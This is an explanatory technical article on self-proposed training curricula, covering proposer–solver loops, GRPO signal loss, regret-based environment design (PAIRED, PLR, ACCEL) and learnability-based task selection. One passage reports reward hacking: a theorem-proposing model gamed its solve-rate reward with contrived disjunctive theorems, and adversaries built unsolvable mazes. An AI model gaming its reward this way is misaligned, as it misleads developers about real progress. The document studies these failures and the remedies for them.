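# Trivial, repetitive and unsolvable tasks in self-proposed training curricula

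## How a model that sets its own tasks can go wrong

A self-proposed training curriculum is a set of practice tasks that a machine-learning system generates for itself. Normally people create the tasks, such as maths problems, coding exercises or simulated mazes, and supply the answers. In a self-proposed curriculum, one model, the proposer, invents the tasks and another, the solver, trains on them. Often a single model fills both roles, with a different prompt for each. Researchers call this kind of training self-play, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents.

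Self-proposed tasks are attractive because experts need time to write good problems with reliable answers, and Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, argue that this effort may soon become unsustainable as reasoning models advance. A proposer can write an endless supply of tasks and could, in principle, match each one to what the solver is ready to learn. In practice, proposers tend to drift towards unsolvable tasks, tasks the solver has already mastered, near-copies of earlier tasks, tasks with wrong answers, and tasks that earn the proposer its reward without improving the solver.

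### The propose-and-solve loop

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a procedure assigns the attempt a number, called the reward, and an update adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. In self-play, both roles usually learn this way. One round of the system that Zhao and colleagues built around Python programs goes roughly as follows.

1. The proposer writes a task. Its prompt contains a few earlier tasks and asks for a different one. The reply might be a short function that reverses a list and drops the first item, together with the input [3, 1, 2].
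2. A check decides whether the task may enter the training data. Python runs the function, and the output, [1, 3], becomes the correct answer. A check with this power of admission is a validity gate.
3. The solver attempts the task several times. It sees the function and the input and predicts the output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
4. A verifier, meaning the program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, marks each attempt 1 or 0. The share of 1s estimates the success rate, p, which is the probability that the current solver solves this task.
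5. Both roles update. The solver's reward is its mark, and the proposer's reward is some function of p.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses eight fresh attempts to set the proposer's reward and groups of sixteen to train the solver. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains the proposer and solver as separate models on mathematical theorems, with the proof checker Lean as verifier. The designs share a gap in step 5. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver currently succeeds, and nothing in the loop measures whether attempting the tasks improves the solver.

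### Three tasks, eight attempts each

Many systems update the solver by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits to the DeepSeekMath project. The rule compares each attempt with the average of its group, the group being all the attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

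Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each of three tasks. Task A asks for a whole number whose square is 2. No such number exists, so the success rate is 0. Task B is a competition problem that the solver gets right 40% of the time. Task C asks for 2 + 2, which the solver always gets right.

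On Task B, three attempts out of eight might succeed. The average reward is then 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The update moves the solver towards the three and away from the five. On Task A all eight rewards are 0, the average is 0, and every attempt equals the average. On Task C all eight rewards are 1, the average is 1, and again every difference is zero. (The standard deviation is zero as well, and the rule treats the result as no update.)

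| Task | Success rate | Proposer's reward if it earns 1 − p | Proposer's reward if it earns p | Solver's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | zero |
| B, sometimes solved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | usually non-zero |
| C, trivial | 1 | 0 | 1 | zero |

The two obvious ways to reward a proposer both go wrong here. If the reward is the solver's failure rate, Task A gets the highest reward, and reinforcement learning makes proposals like it more common. If the reward is the solver's success rate, the same happens with Task C. Neither trend corrects itself. The solver learns nothing from Task A and keeps failing at it, so the reward for proposing it stays at the maximum. Under the second scheme, the reward for Task C also stays at the maximum, because the solver keeps succeeding at it. Training changes p, and therefore the proposer's reward, only on Task B.

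Bay and Yearick (2026) give the general result for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G attempts succeed, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction of the correct attempts and that of the wrong ones. The multiplier is zero when k is 0 or G and largest at an even split. One success in eight gives about two thirds of the maximum. Their proof leaves out a penalty that some versions of GRPO add to keep the model close to its starting point. When all attempts succeed or all fail, this penalty may still move the parameters slightly, though for reasons unrelated to the task.

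The advantage is exactly zero because of how GRPO calculates it. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each attempt with an average over all tasks of the same type, so eight failures at Task A can all receive the same negative advantage. Training then pushes the solver away from eight wrong answers without giving it a right answer to learn from. Bailey and colleagues train only on correct solutions to problems with a solve rate of at most one half. Their method therefore also gets no training signal from Task A, which has no correct solutions, or from Task C, whose solve rate is above one half.

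Tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% are affected too, because each task gets only eight attempts. For a task with success rate p, the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous is p^G + (1 − p)^G. This is under 2% for Task B but about 66% for a task with a success rate of 5%, so a hard but solvable task looks impossible about two times out of three. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

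This waste also occurs in training on problems that people wrote, and one remedy comes from that work. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards every problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. When the developers added this step, the last of several changes, the score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50. The gain might have been different if they had added the changes in another order. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. Better models also fail less, so the correlation alone does not show which causes which.

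### Five kinds of bad task

A success rate of 0 or 1 is a warning sign, but repetitive, wrongly labelled and contrived tasks can all have a success rate of 0.4, so success rate alone doesn't distinguish them from Task B.

Impossible tasks are the best-documented result of rewarding failure. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let an adversary place the walls and goal of a maze and rewarded it when the navigating agent scored poorly. The adversary built mazes with unreachable goals. They also let an adversary apply forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and raised the adversary's maximum strength over 300 iterations until it matched the robot's. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there. Impossible tasks can also arise by accident. Bailey and colleagues drew 5,000 theorems that software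 had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and kept 3,323 after removing those that a language model judged unprovable because of translation errors.

Zhao and colleagues started their system from a trivial task, a program that returns its input unchanged. One such example does no harm as a seed, but if a proposer kept writing variants of it, the questions would contain their own answers. Tasks also become trivial as the solver improves. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes proposers that keep drawing on material the solver has already mastered, so that pass rates stay high while the gains shrink.

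Repetition is harder to detect because each task may be fine on its own. Yu and colleagues generated 1,000 queries from each of several language models without giving them any examples, then computed the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The highest score they report for these models is 12.0, for DeepSeek-V4. They did not train the models as proposers, so the score measures diversity before such training. Training can narrow the range of tasks further, which researchers call diversity collapse.

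A task is wrongly labelled when its recorded answer differs from the one a correct solver would give. When Pu and colleagues ran their loop without a validity gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on hash randomization (which can change the order in which Python prints the members of a set), on how the machine displays decimal numbers, or on side effects of running the code. A solver can reason correctly about such a program and still score 0, because the recorded output came from a different run. When no program can check the answers, some systems use a pseudo-label, which is an answer treated as correct because the model itself produced it, usually by majority vote. If the majority is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

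The last kind of task is one built to exploit the proposer's reward, which is known as proposer gaming. Bailey and colleagues tested their theorem-proving system with and without a language-model judge that scored each proposed theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the judge, the reward depended only on the solve rate. The share of theorems ending in a chain of alternatives ("this or that or the other") then rose to over 80%, and the conclusions grew long and convoluted. These theorems had acceptable solve rates but did not help the solver with the problems it was meant to solve. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, also start from the observation that theorem proposers tend towards artificial complexity, but they treat it as a known problem to explain, so their paper adds little independent evidence of how common the problem is.

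### Origins

Programs that improve by playing against themselves go back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959, where the rules of the game fix the task. Programs that invent their own tasks came later, in simulated environments. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) splits one agent into two roles, Alice and Bob. Alice carries out some actions, and Bob must then either undo them or, after a reset, repeat them. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, t_B − t_A), the time Bob needs beyond her own, so she does best by finding the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. A task that Bob must repeat is always possible, because Alice has just done it herself. The scheme works only in environments that can be reversed or reset.

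In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a network to generate goals that the current agent reaches between 10% and 90% of the time, such as positions for a four-legged robot to move to. The agent gets too little reward to learn from goals below the lower limit. The upper limit is there because training might otherwise keep returning to a few goals the agent has already mastered. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues extended the problem from goals to whole environments. They called it unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm, rather than a person, chooses the levels an agent trains on, such as particular maze layouts. To stop their level-choosing algorithm, an adversary, from building sealed mazes, they rewarded it for regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the agent's own return.

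Language models began proposing their own training tasks on a large scale in 2025. Zhao and colleagues used no outside problems, and their 7-billion-parameter model beat the previous best of its size and type by 1.8 points on a combined average of coding and maths tests. By 2026, Bailey and colleagues were using longer training runs to study the plateaus in such methods.

### Where the remedies part

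There are five competing views on how to keep a proposer useful. The first is to reward regret, which gives a sealed maze no reward because no solver could do better in it. The second is to reward tasks with an intermediate success rate p, for instance through the learnability score p(1 − p), which is zero for Tasks A and C. The third is to reward learning progress, measured by how much the solver improves from training on a task. The fourth is to use a validity gate, which keeps broken tasks out of the data whatever their reward. The fifth is to reward novelty, meaning how much a task differs from earlier ones, since the solver soon stops learning from repeated copies of Task B.

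Systems often combine several of these approaches, so researchers mostly disagree about which ones matter most, and four questions divide them. The first is whether a proposer can distinguish difficult tasks from random ones. A solver that guesses a coin flip succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability score, but the flip is random, so training can't improve the guess. The second is whether agreement among a model's own answers can replace correct labels where no verifier exists. The third is whether proposers, given enough time, learn to game any reward based on difficulty. Bailey and colleagues say they saw the degradation only because they trained for longer than earlier work had, so it is unclear how many of the successes reported from shorter runs would have lasted. The fourth is whether a proposer needs target problems from outside the loop, and whether training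 the proposer helps at all compared with leaving it fixed.

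## The case for rewarding regret

A proposer rewarded for the solver's failures will settle on Task A, the impossible one. Researchers who favour regret reward the proposer only for avoidable failure. They measure this as regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the solver's own. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one attempt.

Rewarding regret works as intended on the three tasks from the previous section. The best achievable return on Task A is 0 and the solver gets 0, so regret is 0. On Task B, a perfect solver would score 1 and the current one averages 0.4, which leaves a regret of 0.6. On Task C, both score 1, and regret is again 0. The proposer therefore gets a reward only for Task B, the useful one, and that reward falls to 0 once the solver has mastered the task, so the proposer must then look for something harder.

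### The minimax-regret policy

Dennis and colleagues give the idea a formal basis. A policy, π, is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and U(π, θ) is the expected return of that policy on level θ. The regret of a policy on a level is

Regret(π, θ) = [max over π′ of U(π′, θ)] − U(π, θ)

and a minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

argmin over π of [max over θ of Regret(π, θ)]

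The rule comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it for choices in which the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Two older rules for the same problem correspond to other ways of choosing levels. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case. It corresponds to a minimax adversary, which tries only to lower the agent's return. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes such an adversary for mazes, in which the agent looks for the shortest path to the exit and the designer rearranges the map to make that path longer. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all possibilities as equally likely. It corresponds to domain randomization, which draws levels at random regardless of the agent's ability.

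Two examples from Dennis and colleagues show how the three rules differ. In the first, policy X scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy Y scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin selects X because its worst score is higher, although Y succeeds on the only level where success is possible. Minimax regret selects Y, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for X. The second example tests random levels, with a score of 75 or more counting as success. One policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. The average is higher for each of these five, at 80 rather than 75, although each fails on one level. Minimax regret selects the policy that scores 75 on every level, because its regret never exceeds 25.

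The general result behind these examples is that any minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. First, every outcome must be a clear success or a clear failure, with a wider gap between the two classes than the spread within either. Second, some policy must succeed on every solvable level. The result follows because failing a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap between the classes, and the policy in the second condition never has a regret that large.

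To explain how an agent could arrive at a minimax-regret policy, Dennis and colleagues set up a game between the agent, a second agent and a level designer. They prove that the first agent follows such a policy if the game is in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and the designer and second agent also cannot gain by changing their strategies together.

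The condition about playing the best response together is essential. If the designer builds only sealed mazes and neither agent has learned to reach any goal, neither agent can gain by moving, and the designer can't gain by opening the maze, since both agents would still fail. This is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. The designer and the second agent can gain only by changing together, with one opening the maze and the other walking through it. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the first agent does at least as well as the second on every level, which is also true of two agents that never move. They also don't prove that training reaches either kind of equilibrium.

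### PAIRED

The algorithm for this game is Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). The protagonist is the solver, the antagonist is the second agent, and the adversary is the proposer. The best achievable return on a new maze is unknown, so PAIRED estimates it from the antagonist's return. One round goes as follows.

1. The adversary builds a maze on a grid with 169 free tiles. It places the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
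2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times. They see only a 5 × 5 patch of it. Reaching the goal after M of at most T steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and not reaching it earns 0.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary updates to raise this number. The antagonist, which is on the adversary's side, learns to score well, and the protagonist learns to close the gap.

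If the maze is sealed, both agents score 0 and so does the adversary. The adversary also scores 0 if both agents solve the maze equally fast every time. It is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, or can't solve as quickly.

The speed bonus also favours the easier mazes among those the protagonist fails. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that reaches the goal in 25 steps earns 0.91, and one that needs 150 steps earns 0.46. If the protagonist fails both mazes, the adversary earns about twice as much for the shorter one. Dennis and colleagues argue that regret thus leads the adversary to propose the easiest task the protagonist can't yet do, and that difficulty then rises as the protagonist improves.

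"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a minimax adversary, made by removing the antagonist and rewarding the adversary when the protagonist's return was low. This minimax adversary built the mazes with unreachable goals. In five training runs, its protagonists never learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random mazes could, and using a population of such adversaries didn't help. PAIRED's mazes started with few walls and short paths. The paths grew longer during training, and its protagonists learned to solve longer mazes.

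The agents then attempted mazes designed by people, with 50 trials per method on each maze, ten for each of the five runs. On a labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, minimax agents in 10% and agents trained on random mazes in none. On a second hard maze, PAIRED succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. All three methods did well on easy tests, such as a room with a few more obstacles than usual, so PAIRED's advantage appeared only in mazes that required long detours.

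The regret signal can be fragile. In one variant, the adversary went through the grid tile by tile, choosing a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing for each. Protagonists ended up solving paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual design. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary working this way builds mostly impossible mazes. These all produce zero regret, so without higher-scoring mazes for comparison, the adversary doesn't learn to avoid them.

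### Where regret stops helping

Suppose a task is solvable, the only scores are 0 and 1, and there is no bonus for speed. The best achievable return is 1 and the solver's average return is its success rate p, so regret is 1 − p. This is the failure rate, the same reward that led the proposer to Task A. Using regret excludes impossible tasks but ranks the rest in the same order, so regret is highest for solvable tasks that the solver almost never solves.

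A solvable problem with a success rate of 1% has a regret of 0.99, well above Task B's 0.6. But there is about a 92% chance that eight attempts at it will all fail, in which case the solver's update under GRPO is zero. The argument that regret favours the easiest unsolved task doesn't apply to maths problems and coding exercises marked right or wrong, because it depends on the bonus for speed, which they lack.

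PAIRED's estimate of regret partly hides this flaw. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist have the same success rate p, and the antagonist makes eight attempts. Its best return is 1 unless all eight fail, so the expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p. This is only 0.07 at a success rate of 1%, peaks at about 0.65 near 26%, and falls to 0 at 100%. The estimate therefore favors tasks of middling difficulty when the agents are evenly matched. A much stronger antagonist brings the estimate closer to true regret, but this can make it a worse reward because it again favors nearly impossible tasks.

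### Choosing levels instead of building them

The next methods still chose levels by how much the agent could gain from them, but no longer trained a proposer. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) had a simulator generate levels at random, scored each level after the agent had tried it, and returned the agent to those with high scores. Their method (PLR) requires only the ability to return to a level, so it works without control over how levels are generated.

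PLR's original score is the average size of the errors made during an attempt by the agent's value function, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come from each point. The error is small on levels far beyond the agent's ability, where the network soon learns to predict failure, and on mastered levels, where it correctly predicts success. The error is largest on levels where the agent has begun to succeed but does so unreliably, so high-scoring levels should lie at the edge of its ability.

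Scores go out of date as the agent improves, and PLR therefore mixes two ways of picking a level to replay:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(by score) + ρ × P(by staleness)

Staleness is the number of episodes since the agent last visited the level. The score part ranks the levels and gives each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β). Jiang's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3 for the maze experiments. With β = 0.1, the top level has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the score part replays almost nothing else. The 30% of replays chosen by staleness keep the other levels' scores up to date.

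PLR improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark with randomly generated levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses PLR's replay formula. But the original method had no guarantee like PAIRED's, because prediction error is not regret and the agent also trains on unselected levels.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, dealt with both problems. They treat the random generator and the replay rule as two teachers sharing one student. If a fraction p of training comes from a teacher that maximises true regret and the rest from random levels, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. This margin is zero when no training uses random levels, but it reaches the whole range when half does, at which point the bound guarantees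 nothing.

Their version, Robust PLR, therefore uses the agent's attempts at new random levels only to score those levels, and updates the policy only on replayed ones. This discards half the experience when half the episodes are replays, yet Robust PLR beat the original PLR on 20 copies of Formula 1 tracks with half as many updates. In mazes, it beat both the original PLR and training on random levels when each method had the same number of updates. Both replay methods also took well under 250 million steps to surpass the result that PAIRED needed 3 billion steps to reach. Like the theorem behind PAIRED, the guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues don't prove that training reaches it.

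### Two stand-ins for regret

The guarantee also requires true regret, but a single-agent method has no antagonist from which to estimate it. Jiang and colleagues replaced PLR's original score with two candidate estimates of regret.

Positive value loss counts only the moments when things turned out better than the agent's value function had predicted. The one-step error is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward at step t, V(s_t) is the predicted future return from the current state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. With a second discount λ for errors further ahead, the score for an attempt of length T is

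(1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on that level:

(1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Positive value loss measures the agent against its own current behaviour, so an agent that has settled into a poor strategy and predicts its results accurately gets a low score even where much better returns are possible. Maximum Monte Carlo partly addresses this weakness by comparing the agent with the best return it has achieved so far on the task.

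The two scores differ on a task with a single right-or-wrong answer. Suppose the solver succeeds with probability p and the value function accurately predicts p. A correct answer is then 1 − p better than predicted, and a wrong answer counts as 0, so the expected positive value loss is p(1 − p), the learnability score from the previous section. Maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − p once the solver has succeeded. Until then, R_max is 0 and the score is −p, so a solvable task scores slightly below an impossible one.

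| Task | Success rate | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but very hard | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 before the first success, then 0.99 |
| B, sometimes solved | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.6 after a success |
| C, trivial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this simple case, positive value loss avoids favoring nearly impossible tasks because it is a poor estimate of regret. In practice, value functions are less accurate and attempts have many steps. In later experiments, described in the next section, neither score tracked regret well. The success of a method that uses these scores is therefore only indirect evidence for rewarding regret itself.

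### Editing levels

A method that only selects levels depends on what the random generator produces. In a large space of possible levels, useful ones may be rare, and they become rarer as the agent improves. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that also edits levels. ACCEL replays a level with high estimated regret, makes small random changes to it (in a maze, adding or removing a few walls or moving the goal), and lets the agent attempt the result without training on it. The edited level joins the collection only if its positive value loss is high enough. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built mazes with more walls and longer solutions than any of the methods it was compared with.

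ACCEL relies on the assumption that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a useful level usually produces another useful one. This doesn't always hold in mazes, where a single wall can seal off the goal, but the test attempt lets the method discard such cases before training. On mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for Robust PLR's, while the other methods failed. With a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times Robust PLR's result.

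Starting from easy levels contributed to these results, more so for the walker than in the mazes. Easy starting levels aren't always available, though. Parker-Holder and colleagues give the example of hide-and-seek, where a level that is easy for the agents may be complicated to design.

### Why learned adversaries proved unstable

By 2022 the best results came from methods with no learned proposer. PAIRED had done especially badly at car racing, where the adversary draws a track by choosing up to 12 control points. Jiang and colleagues found that the adversary's tracks became simpler during training and that the protagonists drove badly even on those. Adding replay to PAIRED helped considerably, but the combination still did worse than training on random tracks.

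Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explained in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that, early in training, the adversary found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist. The protagonist never caught up, so the adversary kept earning regret from simpler and simpler tracks. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round plain circular tracks that the antagonist handled easily, although both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm.

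This doesn't contradict the theorem. The protagonist could have raised its return by copying the antagonist, so the three players were not in equilibrium, and training never brought them there. It does show that regret can reward easy tasks for as long as the solver fails to learn them. (A later section deals with regret that no training could remove.)

In mazes, the problem was instead that the adversary's choices narrowed to a few kinds of design, and its mazes became sparser as training went on. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the adversary's learning problem is hard because it must place every wall before it receives any reward, the number of possible layouts is enormous, and the two agents whose scores determine the reward keep changing.

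Their two main changes were an entropy bonus and an imitation term. The bonus rewards the adversary and both agents for varying their choices, which works against the narrowing. The imitation term pulls the protagonist's choices towards the antagonist's, and in some versions vice versa, so that neither can fall far behind. The table gives average results on test levels that the agents had not trained on. The third column of scores shows the better result from one-way and two-way imitation.

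| Test | PAIRED | With entropy bonus | With bonus and imitation | Best earlier method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Formula 1 tracks, mean return | 26 | 498 | 641 | 531 (Robust PLR) |
| 12 mazes, after training with 25 walls, share solved | 24% | 45% | 59% | 64% (Robust PLR) |
| 12 mazes, after training with 0–60 walls, share solved | 21% | 52% | 47% | 61% (ACCEL) |

The bonus accounts for most of the improvement. Imitation without it raised the return at car racing only to 220 and lowered the score in the 25-wall mazes from 24% to 18%. The full combination was clearly the best at car racing. In the mazes, the repaired versions matched the competition but did not beat it. The best form of imitation also differed between settings, so a developer would have to search for it again in a new environment. The searches used three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes on which the final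 scores are based, which may inflate those scores slightly.

PAIRED's original weakness may have come partly from its settings. Dennis and colleagues gave the adversary an entropy bonus of 0.1 for their tests on mazes designed by people, but the version of PAIRED that Mediratta and colleagues set out to fix had no bonus. The best value evidently depends on the goal, since Dennis and colleagues' search selected no bonus for their measurements of maze complexity.

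Like the adversary, language-model proposers trained by reinforcement learning write each task from scratch, receive one reward for the finished task, and face a solver that keeps changing. The good results of Robust PLR and ACCEL don't necessarily carry over to these proposers, because both methods use scores to select tasks and don't train a proposer to maximise those scores.

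## The case for tasks the solver sometimes solves

On a pass-or-fail task, regret is highest when the solver almost never succeeds, which is also when it has almost no correct attempts to learn from. A rival view is that a task's value for practice depends only on the solver's own success rate, p, without considering the best achievable return, and that the best tasks are those the solver sometimes gets right. The idea is older than machine learning, and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the range of tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for a learner.

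Florensa and colleagues applied an early version of this idea to machines, using tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%. But a band treats every task inside it alike, and a developer has to choose the limits. The learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, replaces the band with a curve that rises from zero at p = 0 to a peak at p = 0.5, then falls back to zero at p = 1.

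### Where p(1 − p) comes from

Suppose a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so that the average score is p. A correct attempt, which has probability p, lies 1 − p above the average. A wrong one, which has probability 1 − p, lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5.

This variance matters for learning because many training rules compare attempts at the same task with one another. Let q be the share of correct attempts in a group, and weight each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. Correct attempts then have weight 1 − q and wrong ones −q, and the average update is

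q(1 − q) × (average direction of the correct attempts − average direction of the wrong ones)

The measured variance is therefore the multiplier on the update. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is the square root of the variance, as in Bay and Yearick's result. Both multipliers peak at a success rate of one half, but the square root falls off more slowly on either side. At one success in eight, the multiplier is 44% of its maximum without the division and 66% with it.

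The multiplier is only part of the update. The difference between the two directions also varies from task to task, and a large update isn't necessarily useful, as the earlier coin-flip example shows.

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived the same score differently in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by asking how far one attempt moves a solver towards the best possible policy. In their simplest case, the solver chooses between two actions, one of which always succeeds, and learns by REINFORCE, an older rule that makes rewarded actions more likely. A failed attempt earns 0 and changes nothing. A successful attempt, which has probability p, moves the parameters by an amount proportional to 1 − p, since there is little left to change once the solver nearly always picks the right action. The expected progress is 2ηp(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. The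 proof assumes that practice on one task doesn't affect any other, a strong assumption for a theory of curricula.

Their general score is p(p* − p), where p is the solver's success rate and p* is the highest success rate that any policy could reach on the task. Since p* − p is the regret, learnability is closer to regret than their treatment as rival measures suggests. The score reduces to p(1 − p) only if the best possible policy would always succeed. Developers rarely know p*, so in practice they assume it is 1.

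### Do the stand-ins for regret find these tasks?

PLR and ACCEL rank levels by positive value loss or Maximum Monte Carlo. On a simple pass-or-fail task, positive value loss equals p(1 − p) only if the agent's value function is accurate. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested how both scores behave with a real agent.

Rutherford and colleagues built a simulator called JaxNav, in which a wheeled robot crosses a cluttered 11-by-11-metre map to reach a goal. The robot senses its surroundings only through laser range readings. They took the best agent that PLR had trained with Maximum Monte Carlo, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent again on each level and compared both scores with its success rate and with learnability.

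Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. The suspected cause is that the value function can't predict returns well when the robot sees so little of the map. On solvable levels, regret is 1 − p, where p is the success rate, so a score that rises with p ranks those levels in the wrong order.

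The plots come from one agent in one environment, and a slight correlation modestly supports the paper's claim that the scores follow success rate instead of regret. The levels that the methods stored are stronger evidence. The table gives averages over training for three runs of each method. The random levels are those the new method, described below, drew before selecting any.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
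|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

The levels that PLR and ACCEL collected were hardly more learnable than random ones. Even the 50 highest-scoring levels had low learnability. The agents could already solve most of the collected levels, so much of their training was on tasks they had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues report success rates, but not the exact share of experience spent on these tasks.

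### Sampling for Learnability

*No Regrets* proposes a remedy called Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which measures success rates directly instead of inferring them from a value function. With the default settings, it works as follows.

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training on the results.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level from the agent's success rate and keep the top 1,000.
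3. Train for 50 rounds, drawing half the levels from this collection and half at random.
4. Discard the collection and start again with the updated agent.

In JaxNav, the best settings were narrower. The collection held only 100 levels, and the agent trained on nothing else.

To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each trained agent ten times on each. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, so that bad luck in the first ten attempts wouldn't count against it. The average success rate on, for example, the worst 1% of levels measures how robust an agent is. Earlier work had mostly used a handful of mazes designed by people, which give less information about an agent's worst failures.

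With a single robot in JaxNav, all methods did about equally well on average, but SFL's agents did better on their worst levels. With four robots, SFL beat every earlier method tested. In Minigrid, a standard set of grid mazes, the methods performed similarly on hand-designed tests, and SFL did best in the worst cases. SFL also beat PLR and random levels in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and the goal change from task to task.

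The comparison was fair in most respects. SFL had fewer tuning runs (60) than PLR (90) or ACCEL (270), and the single-robot tests accounted for the time SFL spends measuring levels. The four-robot test didn't account for that time, because it gave each method the same number of updates. On the same type of graphics card, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL took about 18.

The most informative comparison was with a method that used something close to true regret. It followed SFL's procedure but scored levels by 1 − p and drew only from levels known to be solvable. With one robot, it matched SFL, so the results are evidence against the stand-ins for regret more than against regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues let the method draw from all levels, it did badly, because impossible levels then had the highest score. Scoring by p(1 − p) has the practical advantage of not needing a list of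 solvable levels.

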